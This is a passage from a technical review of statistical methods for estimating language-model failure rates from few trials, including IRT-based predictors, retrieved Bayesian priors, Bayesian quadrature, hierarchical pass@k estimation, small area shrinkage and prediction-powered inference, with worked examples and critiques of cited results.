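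An evaluator who runs eight questions on a single task should therefore expect a smaller gain. Helm and colleagues varied the share of tasks that each model had attempted, with two questions per task. On the HELM suite, PKPS's error was 13.0 points when models had attempted 90% of the tasks and 16.1 when they had attempted 20%. Adding reference models also reduced the error, from 15.7 points with ten models to 12.4 with all 93.

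IRT did badly here because it needs many models to have answered the same questions. Without enough shared questions, it cannot separate the effect of a weak model from the effect of harder questions.

Helm and colleagues also predicted scores on tasks that the target had not attempted, where there is no direct estimate. For these, they blended PKPS with matrix completion, which fills gaps in a table of scores by finding patterns across models and tasks. On the second suite, with half the scores hidden, the blend had an error of 6.9 points, compared with 7.0 for PKPS alone and 9.6 for matrix completion. On the HELM suite, the blend's error was 10.0 points, compared with 10.5 for matrix completion, and it was lower on only nine of the 18 tasks.

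### Targets stronger than the references

Leave-one-family-out tests rarely show how a method handles a model that is better than every reference, because other developers' models are often just as strong. Zhang and colleagues tested this case in a comparison of 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, 18 for language and one for image recognition, with results from 83 to 448 models on each. They ran one set of trials with a random three quarters of the models as references and the rest as targets, and another with the weakest half as references and the strongest 30% as targets. They repeated each experiment 100 times.

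One of the methods, gp-IRT, is itself a blend. It combines p-IRT with a weighted average of the target's marks on representative questions, chosen by grouping similar questions together. According to Bowyer and colleagues, the weight on the target's marks is

w = b² / (b² + σ²/(4m))

where b is the average error of IRT predictions for held-out reference models, and σ² is the variance of individual marks. This is the formula B / (B + v), with the assumption that representative questions have a quarter of the variance of random ones.

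The table shows average absolute errors in percentage points for six of the methods.

| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Similar models, 200 | Stronger targets, 50 | Stronger targets, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on random questions | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Representative questions | 4.9 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| p-IRT | 3.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
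| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

For stronger targets, only AIPW consistently beat the direct estimate. With 50 questions, it did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks and reduced the error by 12.6% on average. With 200 questions, the reduction was only 2.3%. The regression had almost three times the direct estimate's error with 50 questions and more than five times with 200, because extra questions do little to correct its bias.

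For stronger targets, gp-IRT was more accurate than either of its parts and nearly as accurate as the direct estimate with 50 questions. With 200 questions, it fell further behind the direct estimate. Its weight depends on how well IRT predicts the reference models, so when those models are all weaker than the target, b is probably too small and the prior gets too much weight.

Zhang and colleagues also write that the direct estimate beats every other method if it gets twice as many questions, even when targets and references are similar. Their averages support this for stronger targets but not for similar models. For stronger targets, the direct estimate had an error of 3.1 points with 100 random questions, and AIPW had an error of 4.0 with 50. For similar models, the best regression had an error of 2.7 points with 50 questions, and the direct estimate had an error of 3.3 with 100.

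Bowyer and colleagues replied with a study of the same data. They agreed that an AIPW-type correction is best for stronger targets, and advised against using their own regression on models far better or worse than the references. They disagreed with Zhang and colleagues' finding that choosing questions carefully matters little. On pass/fail benchmarks, a regression on selected questions that also used pairs of answers was more accurate than the strongest random-search method in the earlier study. When there were too few reference models to identify informative questions, gp-IRT had lower errors.

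Kawano and colleagues instead recommend random samples, in which every question has a known chance of selection. Random sampling is a hard baseline to beat. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) compared methods on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, at six sample sizes from 2% to 50% of the questions. The average error was 3.9 points for random questions, 3.3 for the tinyBenchmarks method and 5.0 for representative questions. Two versions of a newer method, SparseEval, had average errors of 9.7 and 18.7 points.

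Small reported errors can be misleading without a random sample for comparison. For instance, *ZipBench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average error of 1.2 points on GPQA, a science test, using 504 of its 1,192 questions. A random sample of that size would have an average error of at most about 1.4 points.

### What the average error hides

An average over models doesn't show how often blending makes an estimate worse. In the PKPS study's HELM experiments, the ensemble was closer to the truth than the direct estimate for 69% of model-task pairs, and for 78% with one question per task. In the other cases, the direct estimate was at least as accurate.

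The results also depend on which questions and reference models the evaluator has. In the DKPS study, Ens(DKPS) had a higher average error across all models than the direct estimate for some random sets of fewer than ten questions. With 20 random reference models, the largest errors exceeded 40 points on both LegalBench and MATH.

Absolute error also gives large misses less weight than MSE does. A method that is always off by 5 points has the same average absolute error as one that is exactly right nine times in ten and off by 50 points the tenth time, but the second method's MSE is ten times as large.

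The average error also doesn't show whether estimates were too high or too low. Bowyer and colleagues found that their regression tended to overestimate the scores of the weakest models and underestimate those of the strongest, so it made the least reliable models look safer than they were. Any prior that pulls estimates towards the middle of the reference group can do the same. An evaluator deciding whether to release a model would usually consider it worse to underestimate the failure rate than to overestimate it.

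The averages are least informative about models that rarely fail. On LegalBench with 64 questions, Ens(DKPS) has an average error of 3.4 points and the direct estimate 4.8, but these figures cover models with widely different scores. For a model that fails 5% of the time, the direct estimate from 64 random questions has an average error of only 2.2 points, because its variance is smaller at low failure rates. The prior's error need not shrink in the same way, so the blend could be less accurate than the direct estimate for such a model despite being better on average. To find out, the evaluator would have to compare the two methods on only the reference models with low failure rates.

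## Bayesian updating from a learned or retrieved prior

A Beta prior adjusts the mixing weight automatically. It also gives the evaluator a full distribution of plausible failure rates, which can be used to calculate, for example, the chance that the true rate is below a release threshold. Several recent methods learn such priors from stored results, which may come from similar prompts, from other models on each question, or only from the target model on other tasks.

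### Why three passes certify code better than a prompt

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples*, compared ordinary programs with prompts that a language model follows on each new input. They had language models write ten programs and ten prompts for each of 70 tasks, then ran all 1,400 on about 100 inputs each. Most programs passed every test or failed every one. The prompts' failure rates varied much more, and many prompts were nearly reliable.

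The same three passes therefore support different conclusions depending on the prior. Suppose that 60% of programs never fail, 35% always fail and 5% fail half the time. If a program passes three times, it can't be one that always fails and is unlikely to be one that fails half the time, so the chance that it never fails rises to 99%. Now suppose that 20% of prompts never fail, 40% fail 10% of the time and 40% fail 30% of the time. After three passes, the chance that a prompt never fails is only 32%, and its expected failure rate is 11%.

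The contrast is weaker for better language models. Prompts run on GPT-5-mini were more likely than those run on GPT-4o-mini to pass nearly every time or fail nearly every time, so a few passes on GPT-5-mini are stronger evidence that a prompt will keep passing.

### Retrieving a prior for one prompt

Zheng and colleagues' Retrieved Approximate Prior (RAP) method builds a prior for one target prompt from a store of questions and other prompts. It treats the language model and its settings as part of the prompt, so the same prompt text on a new model is a new target. RAP uses success rates, but the arithmetic is the same for failure rates.

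The evaluator starts with a few example questions from the domain of interest. For each one, RAP uses text embeddings to find the 100 most similar questions in the store. It then selects the five stored prompts that agree most often with the target on the retrieved questions. Two prompts agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong, whereas DKPS compares the content of the answers.

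Each selected prompt supplies one Beta distribution, where a is the prompt's number of failures on the retrieved questions plus one, and b is its number of passes plus one. The prior is a mixture, the equally weighted average of the five curves, so it can have several peaks, unlike a single Beta distribution of this kind.

RAP then weakens the prior in two ways. The first is a discount for poor agreement. It multiplies a and b by

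λ = 1 − distance

where the distance is the earth mover's distance between the prompt's curve and the curve that the target's own trials would give with a uniform prior. This is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one curve into the other. The second is a cap. If a + b is still above 40, RAP scales both down so that they add up to 40. Finally, it adds the target's failures to every a and its passes to every b.

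The table shows an update that uses two retrieved prompts instead of five. The store supplies 498 similar questions, and the target fails four of its ten trials.

| Step | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on the 498 retrieved questions | 49 | 149 |
| Beta parameters a and b | 50 and 450 | 150 and 350 |
| Strength a + b after the discount | about 340 | about 430 |
| Parameters after the cap | 4 and 36 | 12 and 28 |
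| Parameters after the target's trials | 8 and 42 | 16 and 34 |
| Mean failure rate | 16% | 32% |

RAP's estimate is the average of the two means, 24%. A weighted average of the prior mean (20%) and the direct estimate (40%) gives the same number, with a weight of 10 / (10 + 40), or 0.2, on the direct estimate.

RAP keeps the weights of the two curves equal. Bayes' rule would also change the weights, because four failures in ten are much more likely if the target resembles prompt 2. With the correct update, prompt 2's curve gets a weight of 0.91 and the estimate rises to 30%. If the evaluator requires a failure rate below 20% for release, the chance that the target qualifies is 41% under RAP but only 10% after the correct update.

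The cap also makes the discount nearly irrelevant. RAP retrieves at least 100 questions, so each curve starts with a strength of more than 100. The discount alone can bring this below 40 only if the distance exceeds about 0.6, a gap of roughly 60 percentage points between the stored prompt's failure rate and the target's results. In less extreme cases, every retrieved prompt counts as 40 trials, however closely it agrees with the target.

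### How well RAP predicted

Zheng and colleagues tested RAP on 60 prompts for multiple-choice questions, Python coding and simulated household tasks. They measured each prompt's true failure rate on 200 further questions and compared RAP with two simpler priors. The no-corpus prior is uniform and has the weight of two trials. The all-corpus prior is the average of one curve per stored prompt, each based on that prompt's results on all the stored questions. RAP was the most accurate of the three, whether or not the store contained questions from the target's domain. Questions from the same domain helped most when the target had few trials.

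The comparison with the all-corpus prior doesn't isolate the benefit of retrieval, because that prior has no cap on how many trials it counts as. Seven of the ten domains supplied 400 questions each, so every curve counts as more than 2,000 trials, and ten real trials get a weight below 0.5%. Comparing RAP with an all-corpus prior that has the same cap of 40 would show how much of RAP's advantage comes from choosing similar prompts.

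The comparison with the no-corpus prior has a different problem because RAP needs the target's results on the retrieved questions to measure agreement, which takes at least 100 more trials. When those questions come from the target's own domain, the evaluator could estimate the failure rate directly by counting the failures among them, with a standard error of at most five percentage points. RAP makes more sense when an evaluator has already run the target on the stored questions for another purpose, or when trials in the new domain cost far more than trials on stored questions.

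Similar wording also doesn't guarantee similar failure rates. Chemistry and engineering questions had similar embeddings, but their failure rates followed different distributions. Zheng and colleagues rely on weakening the prior to limit the resulting errors. In their tests, a moderate cap on its strength worked best, because a high cap made the predictions overconfident when retrieval went wrong.

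### Learning which questions go together

RAP treats failures on all questions as equally informative. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind project, instead uses other models' results to learn which questions models tend to pass or fail together.

Their prior is a Gaussian process, which treats the scores on all questions as one joint bell curve. It needs a mean for each question and a covariance for each pair. If the reference models have all answered the benchmark, the mean is the share of them that failed the question, and the covariance comes from the same table of results. When the target answers question i, ProEval updates its prediction for every other question j:

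new prediction for j = old prediction for j + (covariance of i and j / variance of i) × (result on i − old prediction for i)

This formula applies to a first question when the results have no noise. The estimated failure rate is the average prediction over the benchmark. Statisticians call this approach Bayesian quadrature.

The table shows a benchmark of four questions with four reference models, A to D.

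| Question | Models that failed it | Prediction before any trial | Variance removed by asking it | Prediction after the target fails question 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 2 | A, B | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | A | 25% | 60% | 50% |
| 4 | C | 25% | 7% | 0% |

A single failure on question 1 raises the estimated failure rate from 37.5% to 62.5%. The predicted chance of failing question 4 falls because the models that failed question 1 passed question 4.

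The fourth column shows how ProEval chooses questions. It picks the question whose answer would most reduce the variance of the estimated average, here question 1 or 2. After question 1, there is no reason to ask question 2, because each reference model got the same result on both. The choice depends only on the covariances, not on the target's answers, so the evaluator can select a whole batch in advance and run it in parallel.

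If every reference model passed a question, this prior sets the question's mean and all its covariances to zero. ProEval then never selects the question, and its formula keeps the prediction at zero even if the target fails it. The estimate is therefore not consistent, because it would omit such failures even after the target had answered the whole benchmark. An evaluator can correct this by using the target's actual result for each question asked and the prediction only for the rest.

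For benchmarks without reference results, ProEval uses the text of the questions and assumes that similar questions have similar failure rates. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target, one version of this method was more accurate than the direct estimate on six of nine benchmarks.

### Choosing reference models and abstaining

ProEval's prior works badly if the target behaves unlike the reference models. Huang and colleagues therefore cluster the models by their question-by-question results on other benchmarks and build the prior only from reference models in the target's cluster. If that cluster contains fewer than three reference models, ProEval gives no estimate.

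They tested this on 78 combinations of target and benchmark with 20 questions each.

| Reference models used | Estimates given | Mean error (points) | Median error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except the target | 78 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Target's cluster | 78 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| Target's cluster, with abstention | 61 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

In the 17 cases where the rule calls for abstaining, estimates from the small clusters had an average error of about 8 points. The rule is therefore good at finding cases where clustering fails, but using all the other models gave almost the same mean error without ever abstaining.

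Clustering also requires the target's results on other benchmarks. For a new model with no record, Huang and colleagues use all the reference models, so the abstention rule offers no protection when an evaluator knows least about the target.

### The claimed saving of 8 to 65 times

Huang and colleagues report that ProEval needs 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods to come within one percentage point of the true failure rate. These figures come from tests of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on four benchmarks. The researchers counted the questions asked until the error first fell to one percentage point, and ProEval often needed only one or two questions.

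An evaluator cannot use this stopping point, because recognising it requires knowing the true rate. The error can also first cross the threshold by luck, since the estimate will be close after little sampling if the reference models happen to fail about as often as the target. With 1% of each benchmark, or 13 to 20 questions, ProEval's error on three of the four was 1.3 to 1.6 points. This is above the threshold but still much lower than the direct estimate's error of 4.0 to 5.3 points on the same three benchmarks.

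Results for other targets vary more. The table gives the average absolute error, in percentage points, when each method uses 1% of the questions. The first number in each cell is for the direct estimate, and the second is for ProEval with other models' scores. GSM8K and SVAMP test school mathematics, StrategyQA tests reasoning with yes-or-no questions, and the MMLU questions are about law.

| Target | GSM8K | MMLU law | StrategyQA | SVAMP |
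|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.0 / 1.3 | 6.3 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 1.1 | 6.5 / 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 3.2 / 2.9 | 8.7 / 3.7 | 6.4 / 0.1 | 6.5 / 0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.9 / 5.7 | 8.4 / 3.6 | 4.3 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 2.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.6 / 11.6 | 10.5 / 13.7 | 8.8 / 5.8 | 8.3 / 12.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 6.3 / 29.8 | 10.4 / 12.0 | 12.0 / 11.4 | 19.8 / 18.0 |

On StrategyQA, ProEval was more accurate than the direct estimate for all 16 targets, with an average error of 2.7 points compared with 7.0. On GSM8K, it was more accurate for ten of the 16, but its average error was slightly higher, at 4.8 points compared with 4.7, mainly because of a very large error on Gemma 3 12B. When Huang and colleagues clustered models by their SVAMP results, Gemma 3 12B and GPT-3.5 Turbo were both outliers, so abstaining on outliers could have avoided some of the worst errors in the table.

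### What "unbiased" means in ProEval's theorem

Huang and colleagues prove that ProEval's estimate is unbiased relative to the estimate an evaluator would reach from the same trials if they knew the prior's true mean and covariance. ProEval has to estimate these from a limited number of reference models, and the theorem shows that this adds no bias on average. It does not show that the estimate is unbiased in the usual sense, which would mean that over many repeated samples it averages out at the target's true failure rate, as the direct estimate does.

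Even the ideal estimate can be far from the truth. In the earlier example, with a true rate of 10%, a prior at 6% and 25 trials, the best blend averages 7.2%, and knowing the prior exactly does not remove this error. If targets come from the assumed prior, overestimates and underestimates cancel across many targets, but each unusual target still gets an estimate too close to the reference average. If the target comes from a different population, the errors need not cancel, and the theorem does not limit them.

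The theorem also bounds the distance between ProEval's estimate and the ideal one, but the bound is very loose at realistic sizes. With 100 reference models, 1,000 questions and ten trials, the 95% bound is above 100, although a failure rate cannot exceed 1. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound becomes useful only if the number of reference models grows faster than the number of questions. To keep the calculations simple, they also assume in the proof that scores follow a bell curve, although pass/fail scores can only be 0 or 1. A version designed for pass/fail data had an error of 16.5 points on StrategyQA, compared with 1.1 for ProEval.

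### Choosing the next prompt without other models

An evaluator can also choose trials adaptively without any reference models. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026), each prompt has its own failure rate and Beta prior, and results on one prompt do not affect the others. The aim is to count the prompts whose failure rate is above a threshold, so most of the uncertainty in the count comes from prompts whose failure rate could be on either side of that threshold.

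A prompt contributes γ(1 − γ) to the variance of the count, where γ is the current probability that its failure rate is above the threshold. The method runs the prompt whose next result should reduce this variance most. Suppose the threshold is 50% and each prompt starts with a uniform prior. A prompt with one pass and one failure has a γ of 0.5, and another run should reduce the variance by 0.035. For a prompt with four passes and no failures, γ is only 0.03 and the expected reduction is 0.001, so the method runs the first prompt again.

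Kher and colleagues compared this method with spreading runs evenly over the prompts. It needed 43% to 44% fewer runs on two agent benchmarks, ALFWorld and GAIA, though these tests had only 15 and 27 tasks. It needed over 50% fewer on MT-Bench, where they compared two models' answers. It had little advantage on JailbreakBench, because GPT-4o-mini responded to nearly all 100 harmful prompts in the same way, leaving few borderline cases. ProEval saves trials by predicting the target's results on questions it has not attempted, whereas this method has to run every prompt but can stop early on the clear ones.

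### Pooling tasks to estimate pass@k

Some evaluations measure outcomes over many attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Developers use it for coding models that can retry a task, and safety researchers use the same calculation for attackers who can retry an attack. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed, so 1 − Pass^k is the probability of at least one failure in k attempts.

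The standard estimate of pass@k takes n attempts, of which c succeed, and calculates the chance that a random k of them include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The estimate is unbiased but needs at least k attempts on every task. With fewer, an evaluator might put the observed success rate c/n into 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, but *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows in simulations that this is biased. For a task with a true success rate of 10%, pass@10 is 65%. With five attempts, this formula gives 37% on average, mainly because all five attempts fail 59% of the time, which makes the estimate zero.

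In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2026) pool the tasks instead. Their simplest model assumes that the tasks' success rates follow a Beta distribution, and they fit its parameters to the results on all tasks. They then update this shared distribution with each task's own attempts, where a now counts successes and b counts failures.

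Suppose the fitted distribution has a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, which means an average success rate of 25% with many tasks near zero. For a task with no success in five attempts, the updated distribution gives a pass@10 of 38%. A uniform prior would give 62%, because it doesn't reflect how common very hard tasks are on this benchmark. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses a uniform prior for each question and does not pool across tasks, though its method allows evidence from earlier tests when there is good reason to use it.

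Pass@10 depends on the shape of the distribution as well as its average. The distribution fitted to the whole benchmark gives a pass@10 of 66%. If every task had a success rate of 25%, pass@10 would be 94%.

Verine and colleagues tested their approach on three coding benchmarks, CodeContests, MBPP and HumanEval. In one setting, where many success rates were close to zero, adding a separate group for tasks the model never solves helped. A Beta distribution alone implies that the model eventually solves every task given enough attempts, whereas adding this group makes pass@k level off below 100%.

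Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, extended this to mixtures of up to four Beta distributions and measured the gains. They used 104 model-benchmark pairs with 80 recorded attempts per task, and estimated the results for 60 attempts from five. The table gives errors in percentage points, averaged over Pass^60 and the mean of pass@1 to pass@60.

| Benchmarks | Tasks | Observed rates put into the formula | Fitted Beta mixture |
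|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, first collection | 30 | 12.90 | 4.84 |
| Competition mathematics, second collection | 30–53 | 14.77 | 6.55 |
| Graduate-level science | 3,600 | 13.65 | 1.42 |

The science benchmark probably gained most because thousands of tasks determine the prior's shape much better than 30 do. A single Beta distribution was enough for every science fit. Part of the gain in all three rows comes from avoiding the shortcut's bias.

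The mixture loses its advantage once the target has at least k attempts per task. In that case, the standard unbiased estimate was more accurate in every comparison, and Tironi and colleagues recommend using it. They also derive error bars from the fitted distribution. Bowyer and colleagues had seen no clear way to get error bars outside Bayesian methods. With 30 tasks and five attempts each, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide.

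### How fast the priors give way to data

The three main approaches treat different things as similar, and so go wrong in different ways.

| Method | What counts as similar | How trials replace the prior |
|---|---|---|
| RAP | Questions with similar wording, and prompts that pass and fail the same questions | With the cap, m trials get a weight of m / (m + 40): 20% for 10 trials, 91% for 400 |
| ProEval | Questions that the same reference models fail | No single weight; one result can change many predictions, but never those for questions that all reference models passed |
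| Hierarchical priors for pass@k | All tasks in the target's own benchmark | Each task's n attempts get a weight of n / (n + a + b), where the data determine a and b |

Of the three kinds of prior, only hierarchical priors need no other models, so a target unlike any earlier model does not by itself make the prior wrong, though an unusual task still can. The fitted strength, a + b, also becomes very large when results vary across tasks no more than chance would produce. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), which uses a hierarchical prior to compare candidate skills for AI agents, therefore caps the strength at 100. At that cap, with 16 runs per skill, each skill's own results keep a weight of at least 14%.

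RAP's cap of 40 implies considerable confidence in the retrieved prompts. At a failure rate of 20%, a Beta distribution of that strength has a standard deviation of about six percentage points. A less specific prior deserves much less weight. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) predicted pass/fail results for 79 combinations of AI system and benchmark, with up to 31 known results for each. The prior mean was the system's average over other public benchmarks for 33 of the combinations and an average over all systems for the other 46.

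Ergun and colleagues tried priors worth between 0.5 and 32 trials and measured the squared error of the predicted probabilities, averaged over different numbers of known results. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. The prior scored 0.200 when it counted as two trials, 0.209 at eight and 0.229 at 32. At a strength of two trials, a prior with a mean of 50% scored slightly better than one with the learned mean. A system's average over unrelated benchmarks was evidently of very little use for predicting its failure rate on a new one.

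## Shrinking one model's failure rates across many domains

An overall failure rate can hide large differences between domains or groups of users. A model that fails 5% of all medical questions may fail 25% of those about rare diseases, so separate rates are more informative. But 400 trials spread evenly over 40 domains leave only ten for each. If the true failure rate in a domain is 10%, a direct estimate from ten trials has a standard error of 9.5 percentage points.

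We can also estimate the target model's failure rate in one domain by blending its results there with its results in other domains, rather than with other models' results. Survey statisticians call this problem small area estimation because they first met it in counties and towns with few respondents. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) explains that some small area methods model every individual outcome, while others need only one direct estimate per area. Of these, the best known is the Fay–Herriot model, which Robert Fay and Roger Herriot developed to estimate incomes in small places.

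### The Fay–Herriot model

Let zᵢ be the direct estimate for domain i, θᵢ the domain's true failure rate and dᵢ the sampling variance of zᵢ. The model has two parts:

zᵢ = θᵢ + sampling error with variance dᵢ

θᵢ = xᵢβ + vᵢ, where vᵢ has variance σ²

In the second line, a regression predicts each domain's failure rate from known characteristics xᵢ, such as the share of earlier models that failed questions of this type. The coefficients β are the same for all domains, and vᵢ is the gap between a domain's true rate and its prediction. The model assumes that the sampling errors and the gaps both follow bell curves. It gives the estimate

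γᵢzᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)xᵢβ, with γᵢ = σ² / (σ² + dᵢ)

This is the weight B / (B + v) again, with a separate v for each domain. If the evaluator knows no characteristics, the regression reduces to a common average, and the method closely resembles the James–Stein estimator.

Suppose a model fails 20 of 100 trials on contract law and 2 of 10 on maritime law, a rate of 20% in both domains. The regression predicts 10% for both, and true rates typically differ from its predictions by four percentage points, so σ² is 0.04² = 0.0016.

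| | Contract law | Maritime law |
|---|---|---|
| Failures / trials | 20 / 100 | 2 / 10 |
| Sampling variance dᵢ | 0.0016 | 0.016 |
| Weight γᵢ on the direct estimate | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Blended estimate | 15% | 10.9% |
| Root MSE of the direct estimate | 4.0 points | 12.6 points |
| Root MSE of the blend, if the model is right | 2.8 points | 3.8 points |

The domain with few trials gains most from blending, but its estimate also depends most on the regression. If the model had failed four of the ten maritime questions, its direct estimate would be 40% and its blended estimate only 11.9%. That is lower than the estimate for contract law, where the model failed 20% of trials. The method uses a single σ² for all domains, so it pulls an unusual domain's estimate toward the regression's prediction as strongly as that of a typical domain with the same sampling variance.

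Estimating each domain's sampling variance from its own results also causes problems. If the model passes all ten maritime questions, the estimated variance is zero, so the weight on the observed failure rate rises to 1 and the estimate is 0%. Calculating the variance from a failure rate shared by all domains avoids this. With a shared rate of 10%, the weight is 0.15 and the estimate is 8.5%.

### Gains on language-model benchmarks

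Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested a more flexible version, in which any machine-learning method can supply the predictions. They estimate σ² by subtracting the sampling variance, as in other empirical Bayes methods, but measure the spread around each domain's own prediction:

σ² = average over domains of [(zᵢ − prediction)² − dᵢ], or 0 if this is negative

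As in stacking, each prediction has to come from a fit that excluded the result it predicts. Fogliato and colleagues ensure this by cross-fitting. They split the domains into two halves, fit the regression to the first half, and use it to calculate the predictions, σ² and the blended estimates for the second. Then they swap the halves and repeat.

They tested four small open models, including Mistral-7B and Gemma-2b, on 12 multiple-choice datasets, treating each combination of model and topic as a domain. Where a dataset had no topics, they grouped questions with similar wording. Each sample included at least ten questions from every topic that had 50 or more questions. They repeated the sampling 1,000 times and treated accuracy on the full dataset as the true accuracy.

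On average, the blend's MSE was about 30% lower than the direct estimate's and 20% lower than the regression's. Lowering the direct estimate's MSE by 30% would take about 43% more questions. In a second experiment, Fogliato and colleagues drew the same number of questions from every topic. The table shows the median, over the datasets, of each method's MSE divided by the direct estimate's.

| Questions per topic | Regression | Blend |
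|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

As the number of questions per topic grows, the direct estimate improves but the regression's bias remains, so the regression's error increases relative to the direct estimate's. At 50 questions per topic, the blend's MSE is still 14% lower than the direct estimate's.

The main exception was BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks. Most of its topics had many questions, so the direct estimates were already precise and the regression was less accurate. On the BIG-bench tasks where models write out their answers, even the blend was less accurate than the direct estimates. The MSE was 0.0010 for the direct estimates, 0.0016 for the blend and 0.0195 for the regression. Since a large enough σ² would have reproduced the direct estimates, the blend must have given the regression too much weight.

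Fogliato and colleagues also removed groups of inputs from the regression to see which ones mattered. The identity of the model and its confidence in its answers helped most, while the wording of the questions made little difference. The regression had mostly learned how good each model was overall, so the blend pulled each topic's estimate roughly towards the model's own average. This works well when the topics are about equally hard for the model. Evaluating one model at a time reduced the gains only slightly.

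The blend's 95% intervals were about 20% narrower than those of the direct estimate, and in most tests they contained the true rate at least 90% of the time. However, this coverage is an average over all domains, so the intervals for a particular domain may contain the true rate less often.

### Several clients testing the same model

Companies that buy the same model often test it separately, each on its own users. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) lets these companies learn from one another's tests by sharing only the average result and number of trials for each group of users, without exchanging individual records.

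SureMap builds its prior from overlapping characteristics. The expected error rate for women over 64, for instance, combines a general level, an effect of sex, an effect of age and a deviation specific to that group, so the estimate can also draw on data from other women and from men over 64. The other clients' results supply the starting point. The method sets the strength of each part by minimizing Stein's unbiased risk estimate and calculates sampling variances from a shared value, which avoids variances of zero.

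In one test, Khodak and colleagues trained a model on Californian census data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then treated the other 49 states and Puerto Rico as clients. With samples a tenth the size of the full data, SureMap typically halved the direct estimate's average absolute error, and it did worse in only two of the 50 places. In another test, they estimated a small speech-recognition model's word-error rate for 20 artificial clients, and SureMap's estimates had 2 to 3.5 times less error than the direct estimates for every client. They had shuffled half of the recordings among these clients, which made the clients more alike, but SureMap was the most accurate method at every degree of similarity that they tried. With data from one additional client, SureMap was already more accurate than the methods that used a single client's data.

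They also warn that shrinkage makes groups look more alike than they are, which can hide unfair treatment. Shrinkage can likewise hide a domain where a model is dangerously unreliable, as the maritime example shows.

### Correcting automatic grades

Often the model's responses already exist, and the main expense is having people grade them. A language model acting as a judge can grade every response cheaply, but it makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small random sample of true grades to correct the judge's average:

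estimate = judge's failure rate on all responses + (true failure rate in the sample − judge's failure rate in the sample)

Suppose a judge marks 12% of 1,000 responses as failures. A person checks 50 of the 1,000 and marks eight (16%) as failures, while the judge marked five of the same 50 (10%). The judge appears to be six points too lenient, so the estimated failure rate is 12 + (16 − 10), or 18%.

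Rearranging the terms gives 16 + (12 − 10), so PPI is also a direct estimate plus a correction. The judge failed fewer responses in the sample than overall, which suggests that the sampled responses were slightly better than average. AIPW, which adjusts a direct estimate with predictions from reference models, has the same form. The "judge" can therefore be any prediction that is easy to get for every question, including another model's result on it.

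Poor grades can make PPI less accurate than the direct estimate. If the true grades and the judge's grades vary equally, this happens whenever their correlation is below 0.5. A tuned version, PPI++, therefore multiplies the adjustment by a factor λ:

estimate = direct estimate + λ × (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate in the sample)

When λ is 0, this is the direct estimate, and when λ is 1, it is ordinary PPI. The best λ is the covariance of the true and automatic grades divided by the variance of the automatic ones. If the judge has graded the whole set of interest, the variance at this λ is

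variance of the direct estimate × (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of grade. A correlation of 0.4 reduces the variance by only 16%, while 0.9 reduces it by 81%.

Even an accurate judge may not help much if there are few true grades. Suppose the true failure rate is 20%, and a judge wrongly fails 5% of all responses and wrongly passes another 5%, so its average is exactly right. With 20 true grades, the standard error is still 7.1 points for ordinary PPI and 6.5 for tuned PPI, compared with 8.9 for the direct estimate. PPI uses those 20 grades to check the judge's average, and most of their sampling noise ends up in the estimate.

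*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) reports a case in which a local version of PPI did worse than using true grades alone. With 50 true grades on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, local PPI had an MSE of 0.029, compared with 0.018 for the true grades alone and 0.005 for an estimate that relied on the judge.

### Shrinking towards the automatic grades

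Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage uses the automatic grades twice. It first uses them to compute a tuned PPI estimate for each domain, then shrinks that estimate towards the domain's average automatic grade. Li and Ignatiadis tune the method with their version of Stein's risk estimate.

Li and Ignatiadis tested this on two real datasets, using true labels for a fifth of the items. They estimated the average star rating of 200 food products on Amazon from the text of the reviews, using a basic language model and one fine-tuned on reviews of other products. They also estimated the share of spiral galaxies in 122 groups of galaxy images. The table gives the MSE in thousandths.

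| Estimate | Amazon, basic model | Amazon, fine-tuned model | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 24.3 | 24.3 | 2.07 |
| Average automatic prediction | 41.3 | 3.9 | 7.20 |
| PPI | 11.1 | 7.6 | 1.15 |
| Tuned PPI | 10.6 | 6.3 | 1.03 |
| Direct estimate shrunk towards predictions | 16.0 | 3.8 | 1.52 |
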